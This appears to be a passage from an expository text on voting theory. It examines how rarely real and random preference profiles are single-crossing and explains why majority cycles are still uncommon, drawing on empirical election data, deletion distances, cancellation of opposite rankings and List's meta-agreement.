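The six strict rankings of three alternatives form a ring, xyz, xzy, zxy, zyx, yzx, yxz, in which neighbours differ by one swap. As we saw earlier, a profile on three alternatives is single-crossing exactly when some alternative is never first or never last. The two rankings that put a given alternative first are neighbours on the ring, and so are the two that put it last. A profile is therefore single-crossing exactly when no voter holds either ranking in at least one pair of neighbours.

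If n voters choose rankings at random, the chance that nobody picks either of two particular neighbours is (2/3)^n. The ring has six pairs of neighbours, so the chance of a single-crossing profile is at most 6(2/3)^n. Correcting for profiles counted more than once gives

6·4^n − 6·3^n − 3·2^n + 6

single-crossing profiles out of 6^n. For three voters this is 204 out of 216, as before. The table compares the chance of passing the test with the chance of a majority cycle.

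| Voters | Chance of a single-crossing profile | Chance of a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 59.1% | 6.9% |
| 9 | 14.4% | 7.8% |
| 15 | 1.4% | 8.2% |
| 25 | 0.02% | 8.4% |

As the number of voters grows, the chance that a random profile is single-crossing shrinks towards zero, while the chance of a majority cycle stays below 9 percent. With 25 voters, more than nine out of ten random profiles have a transitive majority relation, but almost none are single-crossing.

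Real voters don't choose at random, but a large electorate can still easily fail the test because even rare rankings are likely to appear on some ballots. If each of the six rankings of three alternatives has at least a 1 percent chance of appearing on any given ballot, an election with 1,000 voters will almost certainly include all six, which is more than a single-crossing profile allows. The test is stricter with more alternatives. Voters can rank nine candidates in 362,880 ways, and a single-crossing profile contains at most 37 of those rankings.

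### Results from real rankings

In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2022) tested 6,000 elections, 500 from each of 12 collections. Each election had 30 voters and 15 candidates. Most of the "voters" are not people. In the cycling data, for example, each voter is a Tour de France stage, and its ballot ranks the riders by their times. Other voters are weekly tennis rankings, daily music charts or measures of quality of life in different cities.

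Only 138 of the elections, or 2.3 percent, were single-crossing. All of them came from one collection, the weekly rankings of fighters in the Ultimate Fighting Championship. In an average election from that collection, all 30 voters rank 89 percent of the pairs of fighters the same way. In the elections that passed, only about 7 of the 105 pairs changed order anywhere along the line of voters. These elections are single-crossing mainly because their rankings barely differ. Boehmer and Schaar also drew the 30 voters with replacement from a smaller number of weeks, so many voters have identical rankings.

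Weekly rankings are naturally ordered by time. If that order were single-crossing, no two fighters would change places more than once. With the weeks in order, the average pair of fighters changed places 0.82 times, compared with 1.97 times when the weeks were shuffled. But in a typical election, the pair that changed places most often did so 2.8 times. In the tennis data, the average pair changed places 1.3 times, and the pair that switched most did so almost 7 times. Time explains much of how these rankings change, but it doesn't provide a single-crossing order.

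Most evidence from human voters is about single-peakedness. Boehmer and Schaar report that Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found no sign of restricted preferences in five-candidate elections for president of the American Psychological Association. Nicholas Mattei found that only 0.03 percent of three- and four-candidate elections built from Netflix film ratings were single-peaked. We can't infer from these results how many of the elections were single-crossing, since neither condition implies the other in general.

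Bredereck and colleagues say that real elections almost never satisfy either condition exactly. They attribute this to "maverick" voters, whose preferences depend on something other than the main issue, such as religion or race. Even on taxes, as we saw, income may not order voters in the way single-crossing requires.

### Measuring near-misses

One way to measure how far a profile is from being single-crossing is to count the fewest voters that must be deleted to make it so. Bredereck and colleagues show how to find this number in polynomial time. Their method tries each voter as the leftmost and, for each other voter, lists the pairs of candidates that the two rank in opposite order. In a single-crossing order, each list contains the one before it, so the method looks for the longest chain of lists nested in this way.

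For the ballots xyz, xzy, zyx and yzx, suppose the voter with xyz is leftmost. The voter with xzy disagrees with that voter about y and z, the voter with yzx disagrees about the other two pairs, and the voter with zyx disagrees about all three. The first two sets of disagreements share no pair, so a chain can include only one of them. The longest chain therefore leaves out one voter, so the distance is 1.

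One can also delete alternatives instead of voters, but finding the fewest to delete is NP-complete. For single-peakedness, it is easy to find the fewest alternatives to delete but hard to find the fewest voters. The alternatives problem remains hard for single-crossing even if the order of the voters is known. Suppose two alternatives are linked whenever voters switch between them more than once along that order. The task is then to delete the fewest alternatives so that no links remain, which is a well-known NP-complete problem on networks. *Single-crossing Implementation* (2019) shows that every network can arise from some profile in this way, so the voting problem is just as hard.

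An approximate answer is easier to find. Whenever a forbidden pattern appears, one can delete all the alternatives in it (at most six). Any solution must delete at least one of them, so this method deletes at most six times as many alternatives as necessary.

Boehmer and Schaar measured both distances.

| Deleted | Elections that become single-crossing |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 of the 15 candidates | about 15% |
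| Up to 6 candidates | about 28% |
| Up to 10 candidates | about 56% |
| Up to 14 of the 30 voters | about 15% |
| Up to 17 voters | about 25% |
| Up to 20 voters | about 50% |

These distances are large, given that deleting all but two voters or all but two candidates always leaves a single-crossing profile. They also depend on who counts as a voter. When the voters were days in one country's Spotify charts, deleting five songs was enough to make the profile single-crossing in half of the elections. When the voters were countries on one day, every election required deleting at least nine songs or 21 countries.

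A profile can also fail to be single-crossing because voters treat some alternatives as variants of one another. Suppose a city offers several library designs at each of several sites. Voters may rank the sites in a single-crossing way and keep each site's designs together in their rankings, but disagree about design for unrelated reasons. Replacing each site's group of designs with a single alternative then makes the profile single-crossing. Elkind and colleagues report that one can quickly find how large these groups must be.

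### When a few misfits cannot change the result

Suppose an electorate has an odd number of voters, n, of whom k are misfits and the rest form a single-crossing core. If the k + 1 voters in the middle of the core have the same ranking, pairwise majority voting produces that ranking, however the misfits vote.

With 101 voters and 10 misfits, for instance, the core has 91 voters, and the middle 11 are numbers 41 to 51. By the earlier result on supermajorities, if voters 41 and 51 both prefer x to y, then at least 51 core voters do, which is a majority of all 101. So if the middle 11 share a favourite, it is the Condorcet winner, even if they rank the other alternatives differently.

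If voters 41 and 51 have different rankings, the misfits can affect the majority result only on pairs where those two disagree. A cycle can occur only if they disagree about at least two pairs, as with the two middle voters when the number of voters is even.

In that case, one misfit can be enough to create a majority cycle. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, give an example that, with 101 voters, has 50 with the ranking xyz, 50 with yzx and one with zxy. The first 100 are single-crossing, but the two in the middle disagree about x versus y and x versus z, so the last voter decides both votes. x beats y and z beats x, each by 51 votes to 50, while y beats z by 100 to 1.

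The guarantee doesn't help when most voters are misfits, as in many of Boehmer and Schaar's elections. But misfits can cancel out. Two voters with opposite rankings, such as xyz and zyx, disagree about every pair, so removing both leaves every margin unchanged. Suppose there are 101 voters and three alternatives, and at least one voter holds each of the six possible rankings.

| Ranking | Voters | Opposite ranking | Voters | Left after cancelling |
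|---|---|---|---|---|
| xzy | 18 | yzx | 12 | 6 with xzy |
| xyz | 21 | zyx | 15 | 6 with xyz |
| yxz | 21 | zxy | 14 | 7 with yxz |

Making this profile single-crossing requires deleting at least 27 voters, namely everyone with the rankings zyx and yzx. But cancelling pairs of voters with opposite rankings leaves 19 voters who are single-crossing in the order xzy, xyz, yxz. The median voter, the tenth, has the ranking xyz, so this is also the majority's ranking in the full electorate.

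Feld and Grofman proved that, with three alternatives, the majority relation is transitive exactly when the rankings left after opposite rankings cancel are single-peaked or one ranking makes up more than half of those remaining. With more alternatives, this condition must hold for every triple. They concluded that if most of a large electorate votes at random, a small group with coherent preferences can determine the majority's ranking.

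A coherent group must be large enough to outweigh the random votes, which rarely cancel exactly. Among a million random voters, the margin on any pair of candidates is typically about 1,000 votes. A group that adds a margin of 5,000 on each pair will almost always decide the result, even though it may be only half a percent of the electorate.

### How often majority cycles occur

Feld and Grofman describe majority cycles as very rare in practice. Elkind and colleagues cite five empirical studies, published between 1970 and 1998, that also suggest cycles are rare. Boehmer and Schaar report that Popov and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in 6.7 percent of the elections in one dataset and in less than 0.3 percent of those in each of the others.

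In Boehmer and Schaar's own data, 86 percent of elections had a Condorcet winner. The share was about 96 percent in the collections where voters mostly agreed, but only 37 percent where the voters were measures of city life. Some of those measures rank big cities higher and others rank them lower, since big cities tend to have better access to healthcare but more pollution.

These figures don't directly measure how often cycles occur. With 30 voters, two leading alternatives can tie, which leaves no Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle. An election can also have both a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the other candidates.

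Even so, 86 percent of the elections had a Condorcet winner and only 2.3 percent had single-crossing preferences, so exact single-crossing cannot explain why cycles are rare. Sen's weaker condition, value restriction, held in only about 6 percent. Similar rankings, opposite rankings that cancel out, and a small coherent group in a large electorate can each prevent cycles when neither condition holds. An approximate single-crossing order may still be part of the explanation, because it can make such a group coherent.

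### Agreeing on what a dispute is about

People can agree on an order and still reach different conclusions. In 2002, the philosopher Christian List distinguished substantive agreement, which is agreement on the answer, from meta-agreement, which is agreement on what the dispute is about. For example, two people may agree that a budget vote is about how much the government should do and still want opposite results.

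In 2003 List defined a similar condition, unidimensional alignment, for groups that vote yes or no on connected statements. It requires that the members can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it.

Suppose three councillors must decide whether a bridge is unsafe and whether the city can afford a new one. All agree that the city should replace the bridge if and only if the answer to both questions is yes.

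| | Unsafe? | Affordable? | Replace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob | yes | no | no |
| Carl | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers contradict each other, although each councillor's answers are consistent. As in Condorcet's profile, each councillor is alone on one question, so no order of the three separates yes from no on every question. If Carl also thought the city couldn't afford a new bridge, the order Ann, Bob, Carl would do so, and the majority's answers would match Bob's, which are yes, no and no. The proof is the same as for the representative voter theorem. Single-crossing is the special case in which every statement says that one alternative is better than another.

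Feld and Grofman suggest that meta-agreement can come from the news media. If the media consistently describe candidates on a left–right scale, a large electorate's majority preferences will follow that scale even if voters are only slightly better than chance at identifying the centrist.

Discussion may also bring people's rankings closer to being single-peaked. List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this in 2013 with data from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on one common line, before and after deliberation. That share tended to rise, especially on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally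 move closer to agreement on the best alternative, so the increase wasn't just due to people coming to want the same thing.

This is evidence about single-peakedness, which guarantees single-crossing only when there are three or fewer alternatives. A larger single-peaked share also doesn't show that discussion prevented a cycle, since a group can have a clear majority ranking before the discussion.
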